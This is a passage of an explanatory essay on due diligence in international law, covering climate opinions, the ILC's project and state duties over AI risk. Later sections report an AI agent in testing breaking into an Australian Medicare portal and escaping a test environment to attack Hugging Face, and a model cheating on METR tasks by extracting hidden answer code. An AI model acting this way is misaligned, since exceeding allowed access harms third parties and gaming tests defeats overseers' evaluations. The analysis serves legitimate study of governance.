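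ITLOS acknowledged that it would be hard to show how one state's emissions damage another, but held in paragraph 252 that the duty still applies. EJIL: Talk!'s *"Stringent Due Diligence", Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States* notes that the Tribunal addressed only states' primary obligations, not the consequences of a breach.

The ICJ addressed those consequences because the General Assembly had asked about them. In paragraphs 433 to 438, it kept its usual test for reparation, a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and the damage. It said this link is harder to establish for climate change than for local pollution, but not impossible. A claimant would need to show that climate change contributed to the event that caused the damage, and how far the damage is attributable to a particular state.

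Suppose a storm causes 1 billion dollars of damage in an island state, scientists attribute 40 per cent of it to climate change, and one large emitter produced 5 per cent of all past emissions. A simple proportional calculation gives 20 million dollars (1 billion × 0.4 × 0.05). But the emitter would owe compensation only for emissions that due diligence would have avoided. If those were half of its emissions, it would owe 10 million. The Court did not adopt such a formula, and a defendant would dispute every number used in it.

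In a separate opinion, Judge Yusuf criticised the Court for treating legal consequences too formally and doing too little for the most vulnerable countries. The Court partly addressed the worry that nobody could bring a claim by holding that all states have a legal interest in protecting the climate, so even a state that has suffered no special injury can demand that another stop a breach. Because breach does not depend on proof of damage to a particular country, a claimant could seek a declaration or better regulation without proving causation.

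A climate claim would still need a court with jurisdiction. Advisory opinions are not binding, and neither China nor the United States accepts the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction. Much of the enforcement therefore falls to courts that already have jurisdiction over a government. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found no violation in a case about Norway's oil licences in the Barents Sea, but held that a state must assess the emissions from burning the oil before it authorises production. The ICJ had taken a similar position on downstream effects. In January 2026 a district court in The Hague held that the Netherlands had failed to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, and ordered the government to set binding emission targets.

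Vanuatu followed the ICJ's opinion with a draft UN General Assembly resolution on putting it into practice. The Pan African Lawyers Union had already asked the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights in May 2025 for an opinion on states' climate obligations. The court could use that request to decide what diligence requires of countries that have emitted little but face severe harm, and whose governments often have the least money to prepare.

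## The debate over vagueness and the International Law Commission's new project

In May 2025, the International Law Commission appointed Penelope Ridings to study due diligence. That September, two months after the ICJ's climate opinion, she told government legal advisers at the Council of Europe that the three climate opinions had clarified the concept in environmental and human rights law. But she said that neither the ICJ nor the law of the sea tribunal had explained what a "stringent" standard requires that a lower one does not. Critics complain more broadly that due diligence is too vague to guide anyone.

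### What the critics object to

A government that wants to comply needs to know what to do before any harm happens. McDonald (2019), then an assistant legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, argues in *The Role of Due Diligence in International Law* that a lawyer has to consult the particular rule to tell whether diligence is required. His example is how much fact-finding a treaty provision demands. An official therefore cannot work out from the term "due diligence" how often to inspect a chemical works.

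Judges and arbitrators decide later what diligence required, when they already know what went wrong and the danger looks more obvious than it did at the time. Cockburn made a similar complaint in the *Alabama* case, objecting that the treaty left a vague term for others to define. Oyarzábal points to a related worry in Latin American and Caribbean states' practice on foreign investment, that diligence could become a privileged standard giving foreigners more protection than nationals. For example, if rioters burn down a foreign-owned shop and the local one next door, arbitrators might hold that the police should have come sooner and award the foreign owner compensation, while the local owner gets nothing.

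Others suspect that the standard demands too little. According to Ridings, by the early 2000s its variability led some to see it as "soft law" that let states do much as they liked. A government can promise its best efforts to cut pollution and so avoid committing to a figure. Ridings thinks the climate opinions have ended the view that due diligence can be "all things to all people". But a stringent duty of effort still contains no target, and the ICJ did not divide the necessary emission cuts among states.

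Procedural duties can also displace substantive ones. Heike Krieger and Anne Peters, who edited *Due Diligence in the International Legal Order* (2020) with Leonhard Kreuzer, connect the rise of due diligence with a wider shift of this kind. An impact assessment and the minutes of a consultation are easier for a ministry to produce than a clean river, and easier for a court to check. In 2015, for example, Costa Rica lost over the missing impact assessment for its road but won on the question of harm.

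The last complaint is that one phrase covers duties with little in common, such as guarding an embassy, preventing genocide and supervising a mining company. The International Law Association set up its study group to find out whether different fields share an understanding of the term. In the group's first report, French and Stephens asked whether the standards of conduct are similar. The second report, in 2016, identified reasonableness as the common element, which is true but leaves open what is reasonable in each field. According to Oyarzábal, the Association discontinued the group because it could not find a workable way to compare the fields.

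In a 2020 essay, Besson made a narrower objection about human rights. She warned lawyers against using due diligence to fill a gap in jurisdiction. Whether a state owes someone protection is a separate question from how carefully it must protect them.

No single change to the standard would satisfy all the critics. An unclear standard hurts governments that want to obey the law, but may benefit those that want to avoid effort. More detailed procedures would help the first group plan, but they would also make it easier for the second to comply formally while doing little.

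### The replies

Defenders of the standard usually start with lists of factors. Besson identifies six things that make the required care vary:

- knowledge of the harm or the risk
- capacity to take measures
- control over the source of the harm
- the degree of risk
- the severity of the potential harm
- the vulnerability or special quality of those whom the duty protects

The ICJ's climate opinion contains a similar but longer list. Neither list assigns weights to its factors, so a lawyer cannot use it to calculate exactly how much care is required. But the lists do show whether a new fact raises or lowers the standard. For example, a government that learns a gas is twice as deadly as it thought must take more care. When a standard changes with knowledge, the direction of the change is a large part of what a government needs to know.

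Courts can review a state's diligence, which answers the suspicion that states can judge their own efforts. In the whaling case, the ICJ compared Japan's programme with its stated aims, and in the climate opinion it held that diligence must be determined objectively. Technical standards can also provide certainty in advance. For example, the operator of a large existing coal plant in the EU knows that its sulphur emissions must stay within a published limit. Standards provide this certainty only where some body has set a limit, which is why vagueness is a worse problem in cyberspace than in air pollution.

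Oyarzábal stresses that the main elements of due diligence have been stable since the late nineteenth century, when tribunals already spoke of reasonableness, state control, good government and foreseeability. He leaves open whether the many later formulations, such as "best efforts" and "appropriate measures", are incoherent or show that the standard can work in different legal cultures. The variety matters little if judges ask the same questions under each formula, but it is a problem if "do the utmost" and "reasonably appropriate" lead to different results.

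The most important reply is that flexibility has its own advantages. Oyarzábal argues that it lets a court assess a state's conduct in its actual circumstances and helps close gaps where a treaty sets only a framework. The owner of the chemical works would have known exactly what a fixed rule written in 1950 required, but that rule would not have protected anyone from a danger that toxicologists discovered in 1990.

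This reply justifies leaving the standard open to new knowledge. It is a weaker justification for uncertainty about questions that do not depend on knowledge, such as whether a state can be in breach before any harm occurs, or whether it must look for risks that nobody has reported. Lawyers could settle those questions without tying the standard to current science.

### Sirens or a smaller gas store

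The example of the pesticide plant on the border shows how much these replies can settle. The plant has been open for ten years, and toxicologists have just found that a leak would kill about 250 people in the neighbouring town. The chance of a major leak is still 1 in 20,000 a year, or about 0.15 per cent over the plant's remaining thirty years. The government is considering two measures.

| Measure | Cost in dollars | Deaths if a leak occurs | Expected deaths over thirty years |
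|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 250 | 0.375 |
| Sirens and shelters in the town | 1 million | 180 | 0.27 |
| A smaller gas store | 12 million | 100 | 0.15 |

The government orders the sirens and shelters, and the neighbour asks a court to declare that this was not diligent.

The neighbour's lawyer argues that the 2001 articles expressly cover a low probability of disaster, so a small chance is no excuse. The lawyer adds that a smaller store would save another 80 people in a leak, and that a plant worth 200 million dollars can afford the extra 11 million. The government's lawyer replies that the extra money would prevent only 0.12 expected deaths, which comes to about 92 million dollars per life saved. American regulators usually value a life at somewhat over 10 million dollars when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The two governments might save far more people by spending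 the same money on flood defences for the town.

Both lawyers can cite Besson's factors. Severity and the townspeople's vulnerability favour the neighbour, while the low degree of risk favours the government.

A court could follow the whaling judgment and check whether officials had studied both measures and had evidence for their figures. If they had, the court would have to decide whether a well-reasoned choice is enough or whether to determine for itself what a careful state would have chosen. The climate opinion requires an objective determination, but it does not settle how much room that leaves for a reasonable choice that the judges disagree with.

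A technical standard might end the argument. If an international body had limited plants near towns to 20 tonnes of this gas, and the smaller store held 20 tonnes, the government would need a very good reason to keep the larger one. But if the body had told operators to store as little as practicable, the two lawyers would have the same argument over what "practicable" means.

The precedents help least, because most states that lost had done almost nothing. Albania did not warn ships, Serbia took no initiative to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, and Costa Rica produced no assessment before building its road. Britain, which lost in 1872, was a partial exception because it tried to detain the *Alabama*, but too late. None of these decisions compares two serious precautions.

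A court should probably let the government's choice stand if officials studied both measures and consulted the neighbour, though another lawyer could reasonably disagree. But on either view, a government would very likely lose if it ordered neither measure, or if it never heard of the toxicologists' findings because nobody in the ministry was following the research. The standard is therefore uncertain only for a range of cases between clear compliance and clear breach. National courts can narrow such a range by deciding hundreds of negligence cases a year, whereas international courts may wait a decade for the next due diligence case.

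### Principle, duty or standard

Lawyers also disagree about what kind of rule due diligence is, and this affects whether a state owes any diligence at all. Suppose a gang in one country forges a neighbouring country's banknotes, the police know but do nothing, and the two states have joined no treaty on counterfeiting. The 2001 articles do not apply because the harm is economic, not physical.

If due diligence is a free-standing duty, the inactive government has breached it. If it is only a standard attached to another rule, the neighbour must first find a rule that obliges the government to stop the forgers. If it is a general principle of law, a court might use it to fill the gap or interpret another obligation, but would still have to decide what the principle requires here.

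Old authority supports a free-standing duty. In *United States v. Arjona* (1887), a case about forged foreign banknotes, the US Supreme Court said that the law of nations requires a government to use due diligence to prevent wrongs within its territory against other nations. The American judge John Bassett Moore repeated the idea in a 1927 dissent at the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor. Ridings reads the *Corfu Channel* formula the same way and sees it returning in many states' positions on cyberspace.

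McDonald's argument leads to the attached-standard view, because he always looks for the duty in the primary rule. The editors of the 2020 volume likewise treat due diligence as normally a modality of some other duty of care. Besson uses the formula "obligations of x with due diligence", where "x" is whatever the state has to do. But she also distinguishes a standard in general international law from the diligence obligations of special regimes, so under her scheme the standard does not have to be defined from scratch in each treaty.

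In her 2024 proposal, Ridings wrote that due diligence may be regarded as a general principle that gives rise to specific obligations in different fields. The Commission has since made that claim easier to test. According to the International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026), the Commission adopted conclusions on how to identify general principles of law on second reading in April 2026. The conclusions recognise two kinds of principle, those derived from national legal systems and those formed within the international system. Due diligence might qualify as the first kind, because many legal systems have a rule against carelessness, but a lawyer would have to show that the national rule can be transferred to relations between states. It might qualify as the second kind if it follows from sovereignty, as Huber reasoned.

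The ICJ's 2025 opinion favours the view of due diligence as an attached standard. The Court called it "a standard of conduct" and applied it to existing obligations: the customary duty to prevent environmental harm and the duties under the Paris Agreement and the law of the sea convention. It also held that a state commits a wrongful act if it fails to exercise due diligence in carrying out the duty of prevention. The standard is therefore legally binding without being a separate duty. In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Ridings asked whether the Court had nevertheless allowed for a general customary duty not to harm other states' rights and interests. The opinion does not rule out such a duty, but little in its reasoning establishes one.

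Oyarzábal reports that most states in the climate proceedings associated due diligence with primary obligations in some way, but several wanted a broader duty that would apply beyond the environment and without a minimum level of harm. He suggests treating the no-harm rule as the foundation, the duty of prevention as its environmental version, and due diligence as the standard for judging whether a state has complied. This arrangement is sensible for pollution, but someone would still have to identify an equivalent of the duty of prevention for cyberattacks and forged money.

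The dispute may be smaller than it looks. The *Corfu Channel* formula can be the primary rule to which the due diligence standard attaches. Lawyers on both sides could therefore accept that a state must act with care when it knows that people are using its territory against another state's rights. They would still disagree about which rights count. If a state has a right not to have others forge its currency, the government that ignored the forgers is in breach on either theory.

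The classification also matters for arms exports. Under Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, a state that helps another to commit a wrong is responsible if it knows the circumstances. Oyarzábal wants the Commission to examine whether due diligence affects this rule. If "knows" came to include what a careful government should have known, an exporting state could be responsible for helping to commit war crimes because it never checked how the buyer used its weapons. It would be safer to leave Article 16 alone and require those checks under a separate primary rule, as the duty to prevent genocide already does for genocide.

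### Does the duty depend on territory?

Huber derived the duty from a state's exclusive control of its territory. Oyarzábal doubts that territorial control is a sufficient basis for the duty in cyberspace, or on the high seas and in other areas that belong to nobody. He cites a 2025 resolution that addressed how due diligence relates to sovereignty without referring to territory or boundaries. It was adopted by the Institut de Droit International, a private society of scholars.

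The resolution binds no government, but it supports the broader view that the duty comes from sovereignty in general, not just from a government's responsibility for what happens on land it controls. On that view, a state might also have to supervise a company that it has registered but that operates entirely abroad. Specific treaties already require this of flag states and of states that sponsor seabed mining. A general rule would go much further, and governments would want to know how much control over a company is enough to create the duty.

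### The Commission's project since 2024

In the International Law Commission's earlier work on harm from lawful activities, its rapporteur Robert Quentin-Baxter at first used the term "duty of care" but later dropped it. Ridings recounts that he thought the term was open to too many variations and implied a wrongful act, which his topic did not cover.

Ridings argued in her proposal that the legal nature, scope and content of due diligence were poorly defined, and that a study could give states concrete guidance on meeting their obligations. The International Law Commission placed the topic on its long-term programme in 2024. It moved the topic to its active programme on 30 May 2025 and appointed her special rapporteur, and the General Assembly took note of the decision in December, according to the Commission's guide to its work.

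The Inter-American Court and the ICJ published their climate opinions within two months of Ridings's appointment, which raised the question of whether the project was still needed. She replied that due diligence is like a spider's web, with many connected parts in different fields, while the courts had answered questions about the climate. This is a fair defence, since a court decides only what it is asked. But it also requires the Commission to say something that holds across fields, which the International Law Association's study group tried and failed to do.

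Her first report, A/CN.4/792, is dated 4 March 2026. It reviews the material on due diligence since the late nineteenth century, by period and by subject, and lists issues for later reports. It is an introduction, not a set of draft rules. She presented it to the Commission on 29 June, and members debated it in July.

Oyarzábal spoke on 6 July. His speech shows that several members shared some concerns:

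- Forteau, Galindo and Oral observed that treaties do not use the term "due diligence" explicitly, although many contain similar language. That is slightly too strong, since the Treaty of Washington used the words in 1871, but it does leave the Commission to decide which treaties count as evidence.
- Nguyen, Sall and Fathalla wanted the Commission to take each state's capabilities into account.
- Forteau also asked where the line runs between the diligence of states and that of private companies.
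- Many members, perhaps all of those who spoke before Oyarzábal, wanted a fuller treatment of the relationship with state responsibility.

Oyarzábal's main warning was that the Commission could distort its work by using environmental law as the template for every other field. It may be tempted to do so because environmental law has the most detailed practice on due diligence. He wanted a comparison of fields and regions first. Officials can assess a factory before they license it but not a cyberattack before it starts, so a general rule requiring states to make a prior assessment would not suit both fields. A rule requiring states to keep informed about dangers they can affect would apply more easily to both.

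He asked Ridings to move from mapping to a prescriptive approach in her second report, and agreed with her that it was too early to decide whether due diligence belongs to the primary or the secondary rules. He thought the Commission should give courts and governments clear guidance without locking states into an overly rigid framework.

The International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026) Documents* (2026) lists a chapter on due diligence in the draft annual report but no draft provisions on the subject. The next step was for governments to respond through the General Assembly's legal committee, in which every UN member has a seat. The committee considered the Commission's work in four meetings between 26 and 28 October 2026, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). Ridings adds on her web page *International Law Commission*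 that the Commission had asked states and international organisations for examples of their practice to use in the second report.

Those examples matter more than general statements of support. In the climate proceedings and the cyber talks, governments mostly explained what they thought the law was. Evidence of what they actually do, such as how often they inspect dangerous plants or how quickly they answer a warning about a server, would show where a common level of care already exists. But the countries with the largest legal departments may supply most of this evidence. Ridings told the European advisers that engagement with states was essential, and Oyarzábal called for practice from different regions for much the same reason.

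The Commission is unlikely to choose between the sirens and the smaller gas store, and it should not try. It could usefully clarify whether a state must look for risks, whether "should have known" is enough in every field, how far poverty lowers the standard, and whether a breach requires harm. These questions have come up repeatedly since 1872, and courts have answered them differently in different fields. Even this work will take time, and Ridings will probably need re-election to finish the project because her present term runs only until the end of 2027.

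## What international law asks of states about AI risk

In December 2026 no treaty devoted to AI yet bound any state. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, had opened one for signature in 2024, but too few governments had ratified it for it to take effect. Older law, including custom, human rights treaties and the rules of war, already binds states. Several scholars argue that this law obliges governments to regulate dangerous AI, but no international court has ruled on this.

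### A treaty waiting for ratifications

The Council of Europe adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024. Countries outside Europe, including the United States and Australia, helped draft it, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI*.

The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories. Only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May, and no other ratification seems to have followed by December. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the treaty needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members.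 If all four had arrived on 15 December, it would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Australia has not signed it. Under the general law of treaties, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join, but it does not have to carry out the treaty's duties in the meantime.

Under Article 3, a party must apply the whole treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. It must also address risks from other private companies, either by applying the treaty's main obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it will do. Norway and the EU chose the first option, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. Ukraine chose the second, which leaves a government much more freedom. Private companies develop most of the advanced AI systems, so these declarations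 will largely determine what the treaty achieves.

A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still comply with international law. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

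A company that trains a model on an isolated computer would therefore fall outside the treaty. If the company gave the same unreleased model internet access and asked it to find medical statistics, the exception for testing could apply, because the model might open real patients' files. Finding no patient records would not change this, because the exception depends on what a test could do.

### Article 16 and the HUDERIA method

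Under Article 16, each party must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must account for the severity and probability of the effects, apply repeatedly during a system's life, and include monitoring and written records. Each party must also consider whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium. Like due diligence, the article requires more care when the danger is greater and continues to apply after officials have approved a system.

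The measures must be "graduated and differentiated, as appropriate", and parties need to require tests before a system's first use, or after a significant change, only "where appropriate". These words are better read as governing how much a state must do, because the basic duty to have measures for assessing risk has no such qualification, though a government could cite them to avoid requiring any tests. A ministry's spelling checker may need no special test, but a state that required none for a system that allocates intensive-care beds would have to explain why testing was inappropriate.

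It is less clear who could demand that explanation. The treaty creates no court. Parties report to a conference of the parties and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

In November 2024 the Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted a method for assessing these risks, called HUDERIA (for human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment). It is guidance, so parties can use another method. Suppose a welfare agency wants an AI system to flag suspicious claims among 200,000 recipients. Its officials would work through four elements:

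1. **Context-based risk analysis.** They look for features of the system's purpose, design and setting that make harm more likely, and decide whether a fuller assessment is necessary. This system affects poor people's income, and its training data may reflect past bias.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** They consult the people affected, who may know, for example, that irregular working hours can look like fraud.
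3. **Risk and impact assessment.** They judge how grave each harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could reverse it and how probable it is. If the system flags 5 per cent of recipients and a fifth of the flags are wrong, 2,000 people could wrongly lose their payments.
4. **Mitigation plan.** They decide how to avoid or reduce the harm, perhaps by having a caseworker check each flag before any payment stops.

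The agency repeats the assessment when the system or its use changes. HUDERIA is easier to apply to a system with a known purpose than to a general-purpose model with thousands of possible uses, and it does not specify how thoroughly a developer must test such a model's capabilities.

### The argument that a duty already exists

Coco and Dias (2024) argue in *‘Handle with Care’* that two customary rules already require states to take care over AI. The first is the *Corfu Channel* rule that a state may not knowingly let people use its territory to violate other states' rights. In their view, the rule also covers what a state should have known. Suppose state A lets its companies use facial recognition on ethnic groups in state B that the software was never trained to recognise. A should have known that this could injure B's people, because AI often fails on cases unlike its training data.

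Their second rule is the duty to prevent significant harm across borders, which can apply as soon as a risk exists. One example is a private group that uses AI to extract private data from another country. They propose that states meet both duties through impact assessments, testing, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation.

Coco and Dias think a state breaches the second rule only when harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victim. This does not fit the 2001 articles well, under which a state that took due care owes nothing and is in breach only if it was careless, even if someone else compensates the victim. For the *Corfu Channel* rule, they also require that the harmful act has taken place, citing the 2007 *Bosnian Genocide* judgment. The ICJ dropped that requirement for genocide in November 2026.

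The law of armed conflict provides firmer support. The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have agreed that this law applies fully to autonomous weapons. Coco and Dias add that the duty to ensure respect for this law applies even in peacetime, and so covers states that develop or sell AI for use in war.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the more ambitious argument that international law requires governments to regulate AI so as to reduce the risk of human extinction. They acknowledge that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI poses this threat, and that most experts who warn of it do not call it highly probable. But they argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so uncertainty does not excuse inaction. They also rely on states' duty under human rights law to protect life.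 They criticize the Framework Convention for not specifically addressing the risk of extinction.

The claim that precaution is customary law is open to dispute, because the seabed chamber found in 2011 only a trend towards making it so. But the argument may not depend on that claim. Courts have treated precaution as part of due diligence, so if a state must protect life diligently, it must also take precautions. Since 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, has said that states must take reasonable measures against reasonably foreseeable threats to life from private actors. Extinction would also kill a state's own people, so the argument applies whether or not a government owes human rights duties to foreigners abroad.

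The argument relies too heavily on the claim that the risk is not zero. With eight billion people alive, even a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, which could justify almost any restriction. One could make the same calculation for many imaginary disasters. The 2011 test of "plausible indications" of risk is better because it requires some evidence. Even if AI meets that test, the duty to investigate and respond proportionately doesn't specify what a state must do. One government might ban the largest training projects while another only required tests and incident reports, and both could claim to have complied.

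More recent work deals with AI agents, which can run computer code or make purchases without a person directing each step. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a 2025 article by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, says that international law "arguably" requires care from states that let companies develop agents on their territory. This duty would cover malfunctions as well as misuse. The article warns that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state. But due diligence does not require attribution, as the first phase of the Tehran hostage crisis showed.

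### Four difficulties

The 2001 articles apply only to harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, so they do not clearly cover software. Coco and Dias reply that the duty to prevent harm is older and broader than the articles. They cite claims for anxiety about nuclear damage and for the cost of relocating people. Those examples are weak support because both losses arose from a physical danger. They show that a state may have to pay for non-physical losses, but not that its duty extends to activities with no physical effects abroad. The *Corfu Channel* rule is a better basis for a claim about hacking because it protects other states' rights and does not require physical consequences.

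A government can foresee a kind of harm without predicting exactly how it will happen. When it licenses a pesticide plant, for example, it can foresee a leak without knowing which valve will fail. Similarly, nobody can predict exactly what an AI agent will do, but if officials know that agents sometimes break into other people's computers during tests, that kind of harm is foreseeable. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that even sophisticated assessments cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in real use. This is a good reason to monitor AI systems after release, but it does not excuse a government that assesses nothing. A new UN scientific panel of 40 experts will publish assessments of AI's risks, which may make it harder for governments to claim they did not know about them.

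Causation is harder to prove. In one of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's model, and the chatbot gives patients false information. The developer, the company and the regulators in both countries may have contributed, so a claimant seeking compensation would struggle to prove that proper care by one government would have prevented the injury. Because even careful governments will miss some harms, Tran considers alternatives such as strict liability and shared compensation funds, which exist for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries.

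The lack of state practice is the most serious difficulty. The EU's AI Act shows that governments regulate AI, but not that they believe customary law requires it. No state appears to have said that custom requires it to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction, or to ensure that advanced models are tested. The case for a duty is somewhat stronger for hacking by AI agents. France, Japan and other governments that consider cyber due diligence binding would have little reason to exempt an attack just because an AI system carried it out. The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, does not accept that general duty.

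### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

During an internal evaluation in June 2026, OpenAI asked an AI agent to research Australian medical spending. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a health research institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

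The agent got the portal's server to run commands without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal* reports that the portal holds no individual patient data. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls the breach possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

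| Date, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal, and Australian systems do not detect it |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the breach after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for reports of security flaws |
| 11 September | Staff find the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw |
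| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | News of the breach becomes public |

The agent belonged to a private company, so its actions were not those of the United States. The legal question is whether the United States, as the state of origin, took reasonable care. There is no public sign that American officials knew of this breach before September. Whether they should have foreseen such breaches depends on the date. OpenAI disclosed only in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A government that had no rules on internal tests in June could say the danger was still largely theoretical, but that defence was much weaker by August.

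The US government had considerable power over AI developers. In the same month as the breach, it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). Supervising tests inside a company may require different legal powers from restricting access abroad. But the US could not use gaps in its own law as an excuse, a defence that failed for Britain in the *Alabama* case.

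In October, three US agencies responded by publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an agent under training or evaluation takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. The White House also called on companies to disclose incidents immediately (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*, 2026). Officials could have taken these steps earlier, and the steps may still fall short of due diligence, which in *Pulp Mills* meant adopting rules and enforcing them.

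California went further in November, when its attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that poor oversight of tests led to the "entirely foreseeable" Hugging Face attack and at least 80 other cyber incidents (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). The complaint also mentions attacks on foreign government systems containing medical information, according to the Russian trade outlet Sostav (2026, *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*). International law treats the conduct of California's officials as conduct of the United States. The suit could therefore count in Washington's favour, since Mexico was liable in the *Janes* case because it had failed to pursue the culprit.

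The threshold of harm would be a serious obstacle to an Australian claim. Reading file names and leaving a test file probably did not cause significant harm, and governments disagree about whether merely entering another state's computers violates its sovereignty. Australia could argue that due diligence concerns the risk of harm, and that an agent able to run instructions on a government server might have done far worse. This argument is reasonable, especially if California can prove dozens of similar incidents.

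### What notification would have required

The advance notice that the 2001 articles require works for a factory, because officials know which country is downwind. An AI agent tested with internet access could reach a server almost anywhere, so the United States would have had to warn nearly every government about nearly every such test. Requiring companies to isolate risky tests from the internet would be more practical.

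Notice after an incident is easier to arrange. Under Article 17 of the 2001 articles, the state of origin must notify any state likely to be affected by an emergency, without delay and by the fastest means available, and share the relevant information. The article may not cover software, but Albania's duty to warn ships in the *Corfu Channel* case rested on similar reasoning. The United States could have warned Australia only of what it knew, so it would first have needed a rule requiring companies to report such breaches to it.

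If a rule had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of 12 August, American officials could have used the UN's directory of cyber contacts to alert Australia by about 15 August, 26 days before the company's email. The warning would still have been useful, because the flaw in the portal was there for Australian staff to confirm in September. ITPro reports that OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", but a first warning can be short and provisional, with details to follow.

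If the United States had a duty to notify, the company's email would not have fulfilled it, just as the mill companies in *Pulp Mills* could not give notice on Uruguay's behalf. Australia was also slow, since the prime minister's office did not learn of the email for nine days.

The Framework Convention would have helped only a little, even if both countries had been parties. It could have covered the test as testing that may interfere with rights. Article 25 also requires parties to share information about AI risks, including those that arise in research, but only "as appropriate" and with no deadline.

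Australia directed its complaint at OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, of the country's "extreme concern", and a taskforce is examining whether anyone committed a crime. The government also plans an AI safety law for 2027. It does not appear to have accused the United States of breaching international law, and no court has considered whether the United States did. Australia may have had diplomatic reasons not to accuse a close ally, so its silence does not prove that it thinks the United States owed it no duty.

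## Due diligence as a standard for evaluating AI capabilities

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, including things that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Neither the Framework Convention nor the HUDERIA method specifies how thorough such a test must be. Similarly, the ICJ in *Pulp Mills* required an environmental assessment without fixing its contents, but it required the state to be diligent in making one. That approach suits AI models well because nobody can prove what a model is unable to do.

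### What a low score proves

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7 per cent with one test set-up and 99.9 per cent with another.

The set-ups differed in the harness, the software that passes each game to the model and sends the model's moves back. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The second harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long records of play. The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort the testers set. With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

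OpenAI had noticed the same effect in July. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. The standard harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

ARC Prize has good reason to keep the standard harness, which lets people compare different companies' models on equal terms. But the two kinds of score are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the news site had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. For a safety test, the score with all the maker's features switched on is usually more useful, since a criminal can pay for those features too.

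Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, further training and more computing time. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, explains in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that good elicitation helps testers avoid underestimating a model. A model may fail a task only because the testers chose a poor set-up, whereas success shows that it can do the task under the conditions of the test.

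Even a success can be hard to interpret. METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

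| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

Suppose a law required every developer to establish its model's true maximum ability. An official checking compliance would have to know that maximum, but could look for it only by running more tests with the same weakness. Another tester could show that the developer had missed something by getting a higher score. But nobody could show that the developer had found everything, so even a conscientious developer would never know whether it had complied.

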